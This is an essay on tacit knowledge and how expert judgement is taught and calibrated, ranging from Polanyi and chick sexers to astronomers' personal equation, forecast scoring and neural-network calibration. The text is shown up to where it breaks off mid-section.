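A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride well. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains this by distinguishing focal awareness, which is attending to a thing, from subsidiary awareness, which is relying on it while attending to something else. A blindfolded man feeling his way with a stick at first notices it jerking against his palm. With practice, he feels the kerb at the far end and attends to that, while still relying on the pressure against his palm.

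On this account, recognition works in the same way. People know a friend's face at a glance, but almost any description they could give would fit millions of others. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features that a witness could combine into a likeness, but even then the picture was only one clue among others. A medical student learns the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but can't use the list until she has practised at the bedside. A radiologist would likewise rely on the texture and edge of a patch on a scan, and on her memory of many normal scans, while attending to the tumour they seem to indicate.

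People may be conscious of the clues they rely on. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of his body, though he could not state the principles that keep him upright. As an example of unconscious clues, Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The participants came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when asked which they were. Polanyi adds that people can readily notice such clues once somebody has identified them, so tacit knowledge may not remain tacit.

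### Why attention and rules fall short

Polanyi argues that nobody can rely on a clue while attending only to that clue, and that a performance would break down completely if the performer attended only to the elements of the skill. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Someone who repeats "table" twenty times while concentrating on her lips and tongue finds that the word becomes meaningless sound. This limits what we can learn by questioning experts as they work, because a radiologist who has to report each clue as she uses it may no longer be reading the scan in her usual way.

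The claim is about a practised performer mid-performance. Polanyi accepts that studying the movements of a skill can help in training, and that someone who analyses a face and then puts the parts back together can understand it better. But a learner who has mastered each movement separately still has to discover the knack of coordinating them.

Explicit rules have a similar limit. Polanyi's 1958 book gives one for balancing on a bicycle: steer towards the side on which you are falling, in a curve that depends on your lean and your speed. The radius of the curve is

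$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the angle of lean and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed, it is about 7 metres. Cyclists roughly conform to this rule, but few of them know it and nobody learns to ride by calculating it. *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), a blog post on the book, quotes Polanyi's general description of rules "which are not known as such to the person following them".

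Experts state some rules of thumb, which Polanyi calls maxims, but these help only people who already have some of the skill. "Beware of ragged edges" is useful to a trainee who can tell a ragged edge on a scan from a blurred one. By Polanyi's general argument, defining a tumour by its features replaces the problem of recognising tumours with the problem of recognising those features, because no two ragged edges are alike. Further definitions raise the same problem again. At some point a teacher has to show examples and hope that the pupil grasps what they have in common.

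A rule can also fit a judgement without explaining it. In a distorted room that the psychologist Adelbert Ames designed, a small boy looks taller than a grown man. Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious reasoning, might have said that the viewer assumes rooms are rectangular. Polanyi replies that the viewer could just as well assume that boys are shorter than men, and conclude that the room is crooked. The reasoning does not explain why the viewer makes the first assumption rather than the second.

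Because rules leave so much out, pupils have to learn from a master. In a passage from Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Polanyi writes that an apprentice who watches and imitates picks up the rules of an art, "including those which are not explicitly known to the master himself". He calls the trained judgement acquired this way connoisseurship, which includes the ability to assess a wine or read an X-ray.

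### Personal but not private

Polanyi argued that knowledge can depend on one person's trained eye without being a matter of taste, and Grene, in *The Personal And The Subjective*, complains that philosophers of science keep misreading him on this point. A radiologist who says "this is a tumour" makes a claim about the patient, which she expects any competent colleague to accept and which a biopsy can prove wrong. Polanyi would call this judgement personal. If she says only that the scan makes her uneasy, she is reporting her own state, which he would call subjective. A personal judgement is a responsible commitment with "universal intent", meaning that the person who makes it submits to standards she considers binding on everyone. It always carries a risk of error. Grene observes that, on this view, only the subjective is certain, because it makes no claim about anything beyond itself.

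Grene finds Polanyi's use of "subjective" ambiguous, because he sometimes contrasts the personal with the subjective and sometimes treats the subjective as one component of the personal. She also raises the harder question of why scientists should credit their own evidence and not the poison oracle trusted by the Azande, a central African people whom Polanyi discusses. The Azande's intent is as universal as a scientist's. She thinks the book as a whole answers this question. But universal intent alone cannot answer it. A radiologist can be fully committed to her judgements and wrong about half of them, so an outsider needs some other reason to believe her.

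### Worked examples and trained eyes

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used Polanyi's idea to explain how students learn a science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and especially in the postscript he added in 1969, he argues that they learn less from stated laws than from exemplars, which are solved problems that a scientific community treats as models. Physics students all learn that force equals mass times acceleration, or $f = ma$. For a falling object, this becomes

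$$mg = m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}$$

where $m$ is the mass, $s$ is the distance fallen and $t$ is the time. For a pendulum of length $l$ at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, it becomes

$$mg\sin\theta = -ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$$

A student cannot work out from $f = ma$ alone how to get from the equation for one problem to the equation for another. According to Kuhn, students often say they understood a chapter perfectly but could not solve the problems at the end. They overcome this by learning to see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved, which they can do even if they cannot say how the two are similar.

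In a 1974 essay, *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn describes a boy whose father teaches him to recognise waterfowl on a walk. The boy points at a bird and says "swan", and his father tells him it is a goose. After enough corrections, the boy can name new swans, geese and ducks, although his father has never defined the words. This is much like training a perceptron, with the father supplying the right answers.

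Kuhn's critics accused him of basing science on individual intuition. He answered that members of a successful group test and share these intuitions, so they are not individual. His answer goes further than Polanyi's universal intent, because other people check the skill instead of taking the expert's word for it.

Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison found a similar reliance on skill in scientific atlases, the books of images that specialists use to learn what to look for. Their book *Objectivity* (2007) describes three ideals. Many eighteenth-century atlas makers drew a perfected type, such as an ideal skeleton that no single body matched. In the nineteenth century, others tried to keep their own interpretation out, often by using photography and other automatic methods. In the twentieth century, many decided that unselected images were of little use to readers who didn't know which irregularities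 mattered, and openly relied on trained judgement.

One of Daston and Galison's examples is an atlas of brain-wave recordings that Frederic and Erna Gibbs published in 1941. The Gibbses wanted readers to study enough recordings to recognise a seizure pattern by eye, a skill they did not think mechanical measurement of the waves could replace. Daston and Galison's history shows that scientists have accepted judgement as a legitimate method even when they could not put it fully into words, and have written textbooks to teach it. It doesn't show that the trained readers were right.

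### A laser, a crystal and three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge where written instructions ought to be enough. In the early 1970s he interviewed scientists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Published articles described the design, but *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that none of these scientists had succeeded using published sources alone, or with help from a go-between who had not built a working laser. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built one, though even that did not guarantee success.

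The length of one electrical lead, for example, turned out to matter. Some builders who copied the layout of a working laser kept the lead short without knowing that this was important, so they could not have mentioned it in an article. A reader working from a circuit diagram had no reason to pay attention to the lead's length.

The second case is about a measurement. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If $f$ is the number of vibrations per second and $\tau$ is the time in which their size falls to about 37% of its starting value, then

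$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

For gravitational wave detectors, physicists wanted materials with a very high Q, meaning that their vibrations die away slowly. In a crystal that vibrates 30,000 times a second with a Q of 100 million, the amplitude would take about 18 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting value. Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow reported very high values for sapphire, but Western laboratories failed to reproduce them for about 20 years, and some scientists began to doubt the results.

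In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes how a team at the University of Glasgow finally reproduced a Russian group's measurement of the Q of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, after members of the two groups had visited each other and worked together. The crystal hangs from a fine thread, and any friction there drains its energy, so the result depends on which thread the experimenter chooses, how he greases it, and how patiently he keeps trying. The Glasgow physicists also saw how carefully the Russians worked, which gave them a reason to trust the published number before they had reproduced it.

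Collins observed only that nobody had expressed these skills adequately, which does not show that they could not be expressed. His later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes three reasons why people might fail to express a skill adequately.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because they want to keep it secret, don't realise that the other person lacks it, or haven't noticed that it matters. The length of the laser's lead is an example. Collins thinks that any particular piece of this knowledge could be made explicit, though nobody could state all of it at once.

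*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. Scientists could in principle work out and write down how people do it, and a machine might use the description, but a person could not ride by following it.

People acquire *collective* tacit knowledge by living in a society. Speaking a language as its speakers currently do requires it, and so does cycling through traffic, because a rider has to understand what drivers in that city expect of one another. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit.

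Tsoukas (2002) argues that people can display tacit knowledge in what they do, but cannot capture it or convert it into explicit knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the laser, where someone eventually wrote down the fact about the lead. Tsoukas could answer that such a fact was never the skill itself, only something that skilled people can use. This would make his claim easier to defend, but it would also mean that builders can overcome many practical failures to communicate a skill without converting any tacit knowledge.

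### Sorting chicks

The best evidence that a supposedly inexpressible skill can be partly put into words comes from poultry farming. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within a day of hatching, when the two look almost identical. Professional chick sexers do this by opening the vent under the tail and looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim in many cases to have no idea how they decide, and to simply see that the chick is male or female.

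In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area on a set of photographs. They compared the circled areas and found a simple difference: the bead is convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched this difference, and Carlson agreed that it was the right one.

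The researchers then tested 36 students and academics who had no experience with chicks. Everyone sorted 18 photographs by sex, nine of males and nine of females. About half then spent roughly a minute reading instructions on where to find the bead and what shapes to look for, and everyone sorted the photographs again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among those who read the instructions and fell slightly, from 59.0% to 54.1%, among those who did not, so practice alone does not explain the gain. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72% on the same photographs.

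After the instruction, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar found that the correlation between the two groups' scores across the 18 photographs increased from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards, where 0 would mean the scores were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell exactly together. This suggests that the sheet described something close to what the professionals were using, and not just another cue that happened to work.

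This result does not show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types. Weighting them by how common each type is raises the professionals' expected accuracy to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. Many sexers also disliked judging from pictures. With a live chick, they can squeeze the bead and watch its shape change, and on the job they are over 98% accurate at about 1,000 chicks an hour.

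The remaining errors matter a lot in a hatchery. One employer in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer earned money only if she was right more than 97.2% of the time, and one with the novices' 89.8% accuracy would have lost almost 3 cents per bird. The professionals estimated that they took 2.4 months on average to reach 95% and two to six years to reach their best accuracy, which averaged 99.4%. They spent much of that time learning rare types.

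The sexers could also explain more than their reputation suggests. They told Biederman and Shiffrar that they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference. They had trained by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. Much of their skill was therefore relational in Collins's sense, since someone could have explained the basic contrast but their training left it out. Handling the chick and recognising the rarest types may still depend on practice.

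The experiment also limits how far Polanyi's warning about attention applies, because looking directly at one critical clue improved the novices' performance. They had no practised way of seeing to disrupt, so the result is compatible with his claim about experts, but it shows that isolating a clue can be a good way to start learning.

### The same skill in parameters and in a person

A radiologist and a network can both acquire a skill from examples with known answers, much as Kuhn's boy learned to recognise swans. Training the network produces a file that contains every parameter, and another hospital can copy the file and have the same skill that afternoon. Braginsky's group could not send its skill to Glasgow in this way. The radiologist's training changes her brain in ways that no one can read out, so if she retires before she has trained anyone, the hospital loses what she knew.

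Reading a network's parameters does not give the reader its skill. A doctor who spent a year studying every parameter of a tumour-detecting network would be no better at spotting tumours. Polanyi similarly supposed that a physiologist might trace every relevant clue in someone's visual system and still not see what that person sees, because the physiologist attends to the clues instead of relying on them. Someone who inspects a network is in the same position, and often also cannot tell which clues the numbers represent.

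Trained networks still challenge part of Polanyi's view. He wrote that a complete formalisation of tacit knowing would turn every art into "mathematically prescribed operations", and he thought that useful analysis has to stop short of this. A network that recognises faces is a mathematically prescribed operation, so he was too pessimistic if he meant that no explicit procedure could do what a trained eye does. But he was right about rules that people can state and follow, since nobody built these networks from rules dictated by experts, and no doctor can carry out millions of multiplications at the bedside. In Collins's terms, the file that stores a network is most like somatic knowledge written down in a form that a machine can use but a person can't.

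Language models are a harder case for Collins because they write fluently, which seems to require some of the collective knowledge that he saw no way to make explicit. But they learned from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for one another, and nobody could study the resulting parameters as an account of how a language works. A skill can therefore be completely written down and still be tacit in the sense that a pupil could not learn it from what is written.

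The radiologist can still teach without knowing everything that guides her judgement. She can show a trainee a clear case next to a misleading one, watch where he goes wrong and correct him. A network's parameters provide no such instruction on their own, so researchers who want people to learn from the network have to work out what to teach.

### Lessons from a chess program

Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. It was not trained on human games, so it might have learned things no grandmaster knew.

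The researchers first compared AlphaZero's internal activity along the line of play it preferred with its activity along a worse line. They treated each pattern that was consistently stronger in the better line as a candidate concept, then applied two filters. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that exemplified it, and kept the concept only if the weaker version improved on other positions of the same type. To check that the concept was new, they compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could account for it, and kept it only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games did so better.

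Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions that exemplified several concepts. Next, they saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no verbal rule. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than they had in the first set, though some improved much more than others.

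This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a network without an explanation of how it works. But the study was small, with four players and a few dozen positions each, and it had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. If a player gets 4 out of 12 positions right at first and 6 out of 12 later, the second set may just have been easier for him. In the chick experiment, the results of the uninstructed participants ruled out that kind of explanation.

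The scores also do not show that the grandmasters acquired the same concept as the network. They may have found their own reasons for the same moves, just as a formula can match a stockbroker's ratings without describing how she thinks. This hardly matters to a player who wants to win, but it matters a lot to someone who wants a faithful explanation of AlphaZero.

### How experts' judgement gets into the labels

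AlphaZero could learn without human examples because the rules of chess determine who has won. In most scientific and medical applications, people have to supply the right answers, so their tacit knowledge becomes part of the model.

In *The Importance of Expert Knowledge in Big Data and Machine Learning* (2023), Jens Ulrik Hansen and Paula Quinon dispute the claim that algorithms can find what they need in large amounts of data without prior knowledge of the subject. One of their two case studies is a network for detecting skin cancer that Andre Esteva and colleagues described in 2017. It learned from 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases. Dermatologists had labelled the images and arranged the diseases in a branching scheme, which the developers used to define the training categories. Hansen and Quinon conclude that expert knowledge was essential to the method.

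The dermatologists only had to name what they saw, as the father did with the swans, and did not have to explain how they recognise a melanoma. Labelling is therefore a way to transfer tacit skill without putting it into words, which may be one reason networks succeed at tasks for which programmers could never write adequate rules.

The labels also pass on the experts' mistakes. Suppose that ten dermatologists each mislabel one mole in ten, but on unrelated kinds of mole. Most labels for any given kind are then correct, and the network can become more accurate than any of the ten. But if they all mislabel the same rare kind, the network will tend to repeat the error, and a test that uses labels from the same dermatologists will mark it as correct. Mary, the doctor whose sleep apnoea patients all had bushy eyebrows, could pass her habit on to a network in this way without her or its developers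 knowing about it.

Independent evidence can avoid the circularity of checking expert judgement only against other expert judgement. Esteva and colleagues compared their network with dermatologists on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Reading a biopsy still depends on a pathologist's trained eye, but the biopsy provides evidence beyond the appearance of the skin.

### Whether tacit knowledge makes science subjective

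Philosophers concerned about subjectivity in science have mostly focused on values. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to consider how bad it would be to be wrong, and she cannot determine that from the data alone. *Beyond values* (Majszak, 2025) argues that tacit knowledge and intuition introduce the same type of subjectivity, in that a scientist draws on something personal to deal with uncertainty in a decision. Values help when it is uncertain what would be desirable, tacit knowledge when it is uncertain what is feasible, and intuition when it is uncertain what is the case.

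Clouds are too small for a global climate model to represent directly, so climate scientists add small sub-models and tune their parameters. They have to judge which parameters to tune and which combination is workable with the available computing power. Climate scientists have called this an art that depends on a few people with long experience of a particular model. Experts also use intuition to estimate which parts of the climate system have tipping points, beyond which they may change abruptly or irreversibly. Climate models disagree about this. In one structured survey, experts combined model results, observations and theory into estimates that went beyond the existing literature.

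Majszak calls tacit knowledge personal because nobody can acquire it from testimony. A cyclist can describe riding to a friend, but the friend has to get on the bicycle and learn from his own experience. Scientists in one field often have similar experiences, so their tacit knowledge tends to be similar, but each still has to develop it individually. A personal influence on a scientific result therefore does not necessarily come from the scientist's values.

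That practical conclusion seems right. Two modellers who agree on every question of value may still tune the same sub-model differently because they have worked with different models. The premise about testimony is too strong as a general claim, since Biederman and Shiffrar taught a good part of an expert skill with a single sheet of paper.

Tacit knowledge and values are also probably not subjective in the same way. Majszak classifies a judgement by where it comes from, whereas Polanyi and Kuhn were more interested in what can correct it. A chick sexer's judgement is personal by Majszak's definition, but when sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check its sex organs. Estimates of tipping points are harder to check, because the answer may come too late to be useful, but they are still right or wrong about the climate. Observation cannot settle a question of values, such as how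 many unnecessary biopsies are worth one early diagnosis.

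## How judgement is calibrated without being explained

Egg producers judged the chick sexers they hired by counting the sexers' mistakes, and did not need to know how they told males from females. Such counts make up a track record, the measured rate of right and wrong results on cases whose answers are known. If the mistakes follow a pattern, an employer can also correct for them. Calibration means adjusting a reading, or a stated confidence, until it agrees with how things turn out. Astronomers learned to calibrate one another in the nineteenth century, long before anyone could explain the errors they were correcting.

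### The astronomers' personal equation

In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for recording stars as crossing a wire in the Greenwich telescope 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes the method both men were supposed to use. The observer listened to a clock that beat once a second and judged how far the star was from the wire at the beats just before and after it crossed. If the star was three units short of the wire at beat 10 and two units past it at beat 11, it crossed at 10.6 seconds. He repeated this at five wires and averaged the results.

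Maskelyne believed the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. The observatory set its clock by these crossings, and estimates of longitude depended on the clock. A point on the equator moves about 465 metres a second as the Earth turns, so an error of 0.8 seconds puts a ship there about 370 metres out of place. Maskelyne supposed that his assistant, Kinnebrook, had fallen into "some irregular and confused method of his own". Kinnebrook's letters, which resurfaced in 1985, describe a months-long dispute over the observations. Lund (2023), in *‘A Vitious Way of Observing’*, argues that astronomers might have understood the problem 20 years earlier if Maskelyne had taken Kinnebrook's side seriously.

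The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel read about the affair in an 1816 article and drew a different conclusion. He reasoned that Kinnebrook must have tried to bring his timings closer to Maskelyne's and failed, so two practised observers might differ by a steady amount that neither could help. Bessel tested this by comparing himself with colleagues, and *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) quotes letters that give his figures. Henrik Walbeck recorded crossings about 1.02 seconds later than Bessel, and Friedrich Argelander 1.22 seconds later. Wilhelm Struve recorded them 0.22 seconds earlier than Walbeck, and so 0.80 seconds later than Bessel. Argelander should therefore have been 0.42 seconds later than Struve.

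When Argelander and Struve compared themselves directly in 1823, they differed by only about 0.2 seconds, according to Edwin Boring's *A History of Experimental Psychology*. At least one of the differences had changed in the meantime. Bessel wrote to Struve that nobody could say which of them observed correctly, and that absolute times were unreliable.

The astronomers could still put their timings on a common scale. If Argelander recorded a crossing at 30.00 seconds, Bessel would have recorded it at about 28.78, so subtracting 1.22 seconds from Argelander's time makes their results comparable whether or not either man is right. Astronomers came to call this correction the personal equation. It took time to become routine. Hoffmann points out that observatories could at first avoid the problem by having one person time a whole series, because an error that shifts every star by the same amount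 disappears when the times are compared.

Later observatories tested their staff often and allowed for each person's habit in the final calculation. In 1883 Pietro Baracchi travelled to each Australian observatory to compare himself with its main observer, before the observatories measured their longitudes again. Museums Victoria reports that the differences were typically no more than a quarter to a third of a second.

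A correction of this kind removes only the constant part of an error. Mollon and Perkins checked the manuscript records and found that Kinnebrook's timings were also more scattered than Maskelyne's. The typical spread within a set of Maskelyne's timings was 269 milliseconds in May 1794. Kinnebrook's was 353 that October and 461 a year later, by which time he was rounding most readings to the nearest second. Subtracting 0.8 seconds would have corrected his average without reducing the scatter.

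In the 1940s, astronomers were still finding causes of the personal equation, an observer's consistent bias. *Errors of Time Determination* (Symms and Penny, 1946) found that half of all nightly clock corrections at the Royal Observatory in Edinburgh fell within 32 milliseconds of the true value, and that allowing for personal equations reduced this to about 20. It traced much of the personal equation to a separate task, measuring a slight misalignment of the telescope, which each observer did a little differently. One observer's clock corrections were 37 milliseconds above the group's average, and that person's misalignment measurements were enough to shift them by 38.

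The same measurements also varied from night to night, which explained much of the remaining scatter. Without the errors in measuring the telescope's alignment and level, the 20 milliseconds would have been 10 or less. So the observatory had improved its results for years by subtracting a number nobody understood, but it needed an explanation to find the error that subtraction could not remove.

### Scoring stated confidence

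Many experts give probabilities instead of readings. A forecaster who says that rain is 80% likely is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days on which she says so. A single day can't show whether she was right, and meteorologists had argued about how to judge forecasts for more than half a century when Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, put the difficulty down largely to disagreement over what a scale of goodness should measure. The common modern version of his score, as given in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is

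$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_t$ is the probability given to event $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose that eight out of ten events come true. A forecaster who said 80% every time is off by 0.2 on eight events and by 0.8 on two, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. A forecaster who said 99% every time has almost no error on the eight, but his squared error on each of the other two is 0.98, so his score is about 0.196. The difference, 0.036, is the penalty for his overconfidence and equals the square of the gap between 0.99 and 0.80.

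Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who gives every event an 80% chance can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. Suppose a third forecaster says 100% for five of the events, all of which happen, and 60% for the other five, of which three happen. She is as well calibrated as the first forecaster, but her score is 0.12 because she also separated the certain events from the doubtful ones.

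Practice with quick feedback seems to make people well calibrated. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American weather forecasters gave a probability of rain, it rained about that often. Doctors in a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981) did much worse. Among patients they judged to have close to a 90% chance of pneumonia, no more than about a fifth had it.

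For judges who rarely make mistakes, how much a clean record proves depends on the number of cases. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting $n$ independent cases all right is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so someone who sees no errors in $n$ cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no serious complications in 300 operations can rule out a rate above about 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 operations with no serious complications.

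The cases in a track record need to be independent of one another. If a network reads 300 scans correctly but they all come from the same three patients, the record is closer to three cases than to 300.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Governments often need estimates of things that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a volcano will erupt violently next month. Experts disagree, and the outcome is known too late to show whom to believe. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) sets out a way to weight the experts. The organisers mix the real questions with "seed" questions from the same field whose answers they know or soon will. For every question, each expert gives a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

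If an expert is well calibrated, the true values will fall into the four regions marked off by those three numbers in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With $p_i$ for these proportions, $s_i$ for the actual ones and $N$ for the number of seed questions, the calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The sum measures how far the actual proportions are from the ideal ones. $\chi^2_3$ is the standard distribution for such a mismatch, so $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

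Suppose two experts each give a low estimate, a median and a high estimate for ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true value falls below her low estimate, four fall between that and her median, five between her median and her high estimate, and none above it. Her score is about 0.68. For the second, the counts are three, two, two and three. The true value fell outside his range six times, when it should have done so about once, and his score is about 0.002. The organisers never ask either expert for reasons. They weight each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so an expert can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. The second expert's opinion will hardly count unless his ranges are enormously more informative than the first's.

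Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method in 2017 on 33 studies, by computing the weights from most of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. On a measure that combines calibration with narrowness, the weighted average of the experts beat a plain average in 26 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, and the plain average did better on calibration alone. The method also assumes that skill on the seed questions predicts skill on the real ones, so the organisers have to judge whether the two sets are similar enough.

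### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners decide whether a smudged print from a crime scene and a clean print on file came from the same finger. They can point to matching ridges, but they have no fixed rule for how many are enough. For most of the twentieth century, courts accepted their word without any measured error rate.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs whose true sources the researchers knew. On pairs from different people, the examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of comparisons. Five examiners made all six of these errors. On pairs from the same person, the examiners wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time, and 85% of them did so at least once. The examiners evidently set a high bar for declaring a match, as a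 court concerned about convicting the innocent would want.

About seven months later, the researchers gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs each that they had judged before. The examiners repeated about nine in ten of their identifications and exclusions, and mostly changed the rest to "inconclusive". Of the errors that were retested, they repeated none of the four false matches and 30% of the wrong exclusions. A second examiner would therefore catch many errors, even if neither examiner could explain the disagreement.

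Other tests have given different rates. A 2014 study at the Miami-Dade police laboratory found false matches in about 3% of comparisons of prints from different people, although some of these may have been clerical mistakes. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology left out inconclusive answers and calculated that the true rate could plausibly be as high as one false match in 306 based on the 2011 data, and one in 18 based on the Miami-Dade data. A study by Austin Hicklin and colleagues (2025) used pairs found by searching a large database, where prints from different people can look unusually alike. Its 156 participants wrongly declared a match in 0.2% of responses to pairs from different people, and one participant made most of these errors.

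All these examiners knew they were taking a test, so they may have been more careful than usual. An average rate also doesn't apply to every examiner, as the 2025 result shows. But a juror who knows the measured rates is in a much better position than one who has only the examiner's confidence.

### When an intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that a skilled intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for available cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with adequate feedback, to learn the cues. They largely agreed, although Klein had studied firefighters and nurses and admired their quick decisions, while Kahneman had studied the errors people make with probability and distrusted such decisions.

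Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could often tell that a premature baby was developing a serious infection before the blood tests did. At first the nurses could not say how. By asking them about particular cases, researchers eventually drew up a list of cues, some of which were not in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses deserved trust even before anyone had the list, because their work met Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Sick babies show fairly regular signs, and a nurse soon learns whether she was right. People who pick individual shares or forecast politics decades ahead lack such regular signs to learn from, however long they practise.

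Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who often suspected that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

An expert's confidence doesn't show that the two conditions are met, because people can feel equally sure in regular and irregular environments. An outsider can check both conditions without knowing what the expert is thinking, but the conditions only show whether she could have learned the skill. To find out whether she did, someone still has to score her judgements.

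### Experts against formulas

When a simple formula can predict the same outcome as an expert, researchers can score both. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), on questions such as which students would fail and which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

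In 1970 Lewis Goldberg used a method Hoffman had proposed for studying judgement to fit a weighted sum to each clinical psychologist's diagnoses from a personality test. The formula usually did slightly better than the psychologist it was fitted to, partly because people are inconsistent. It applied roughly the psychologist's own weights every time, whereas the psychologist's weights varied with mood, tiredness and the previous patient. The formula removed this scatter, which is the part of Kinnebrook's error that a personal equation would not have corrected.

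Experts may still be needed to supply the inputs to the formula. Hillel Einhorn (1972) asked three pathologists to rate features of biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and to rate overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did to some extent. The pathologists had picked up useful information from the slides but combined it poorly.

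Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows the professor has just broken his leg. The formula's record includes hardly anyone with a broken leg, so the formula is a poor guide to this case. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often, and in many studies they lose accuracy by making them.

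### Calibration curves for networks

Developers test learned models much as fingerprint examiners are tested. They set aside some cases before training and use them only to measure the model's errors. A model that has merely memorised its training cases will do badly on the held-out ones.

Evaluators check a model's confidence by grouping held-out cases by the probability it assigned and comparing each group with the actual outcomes. If a network assigned a tumour probability of about 90% to each of 200 scans and 140 of the patients had a tumour, it was right 70% of the time and is overconfident in that range. A calibration curve plots accuracy against confidence for all the groups, and the expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

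Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the image-recognition networks of the time were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones, although they were also more accurate. The most effective remedy they tested is very simple. A network with two possible answers turns its internal score $z$ into a probability, and the remedy divides the score by a constant $T$ first:

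$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

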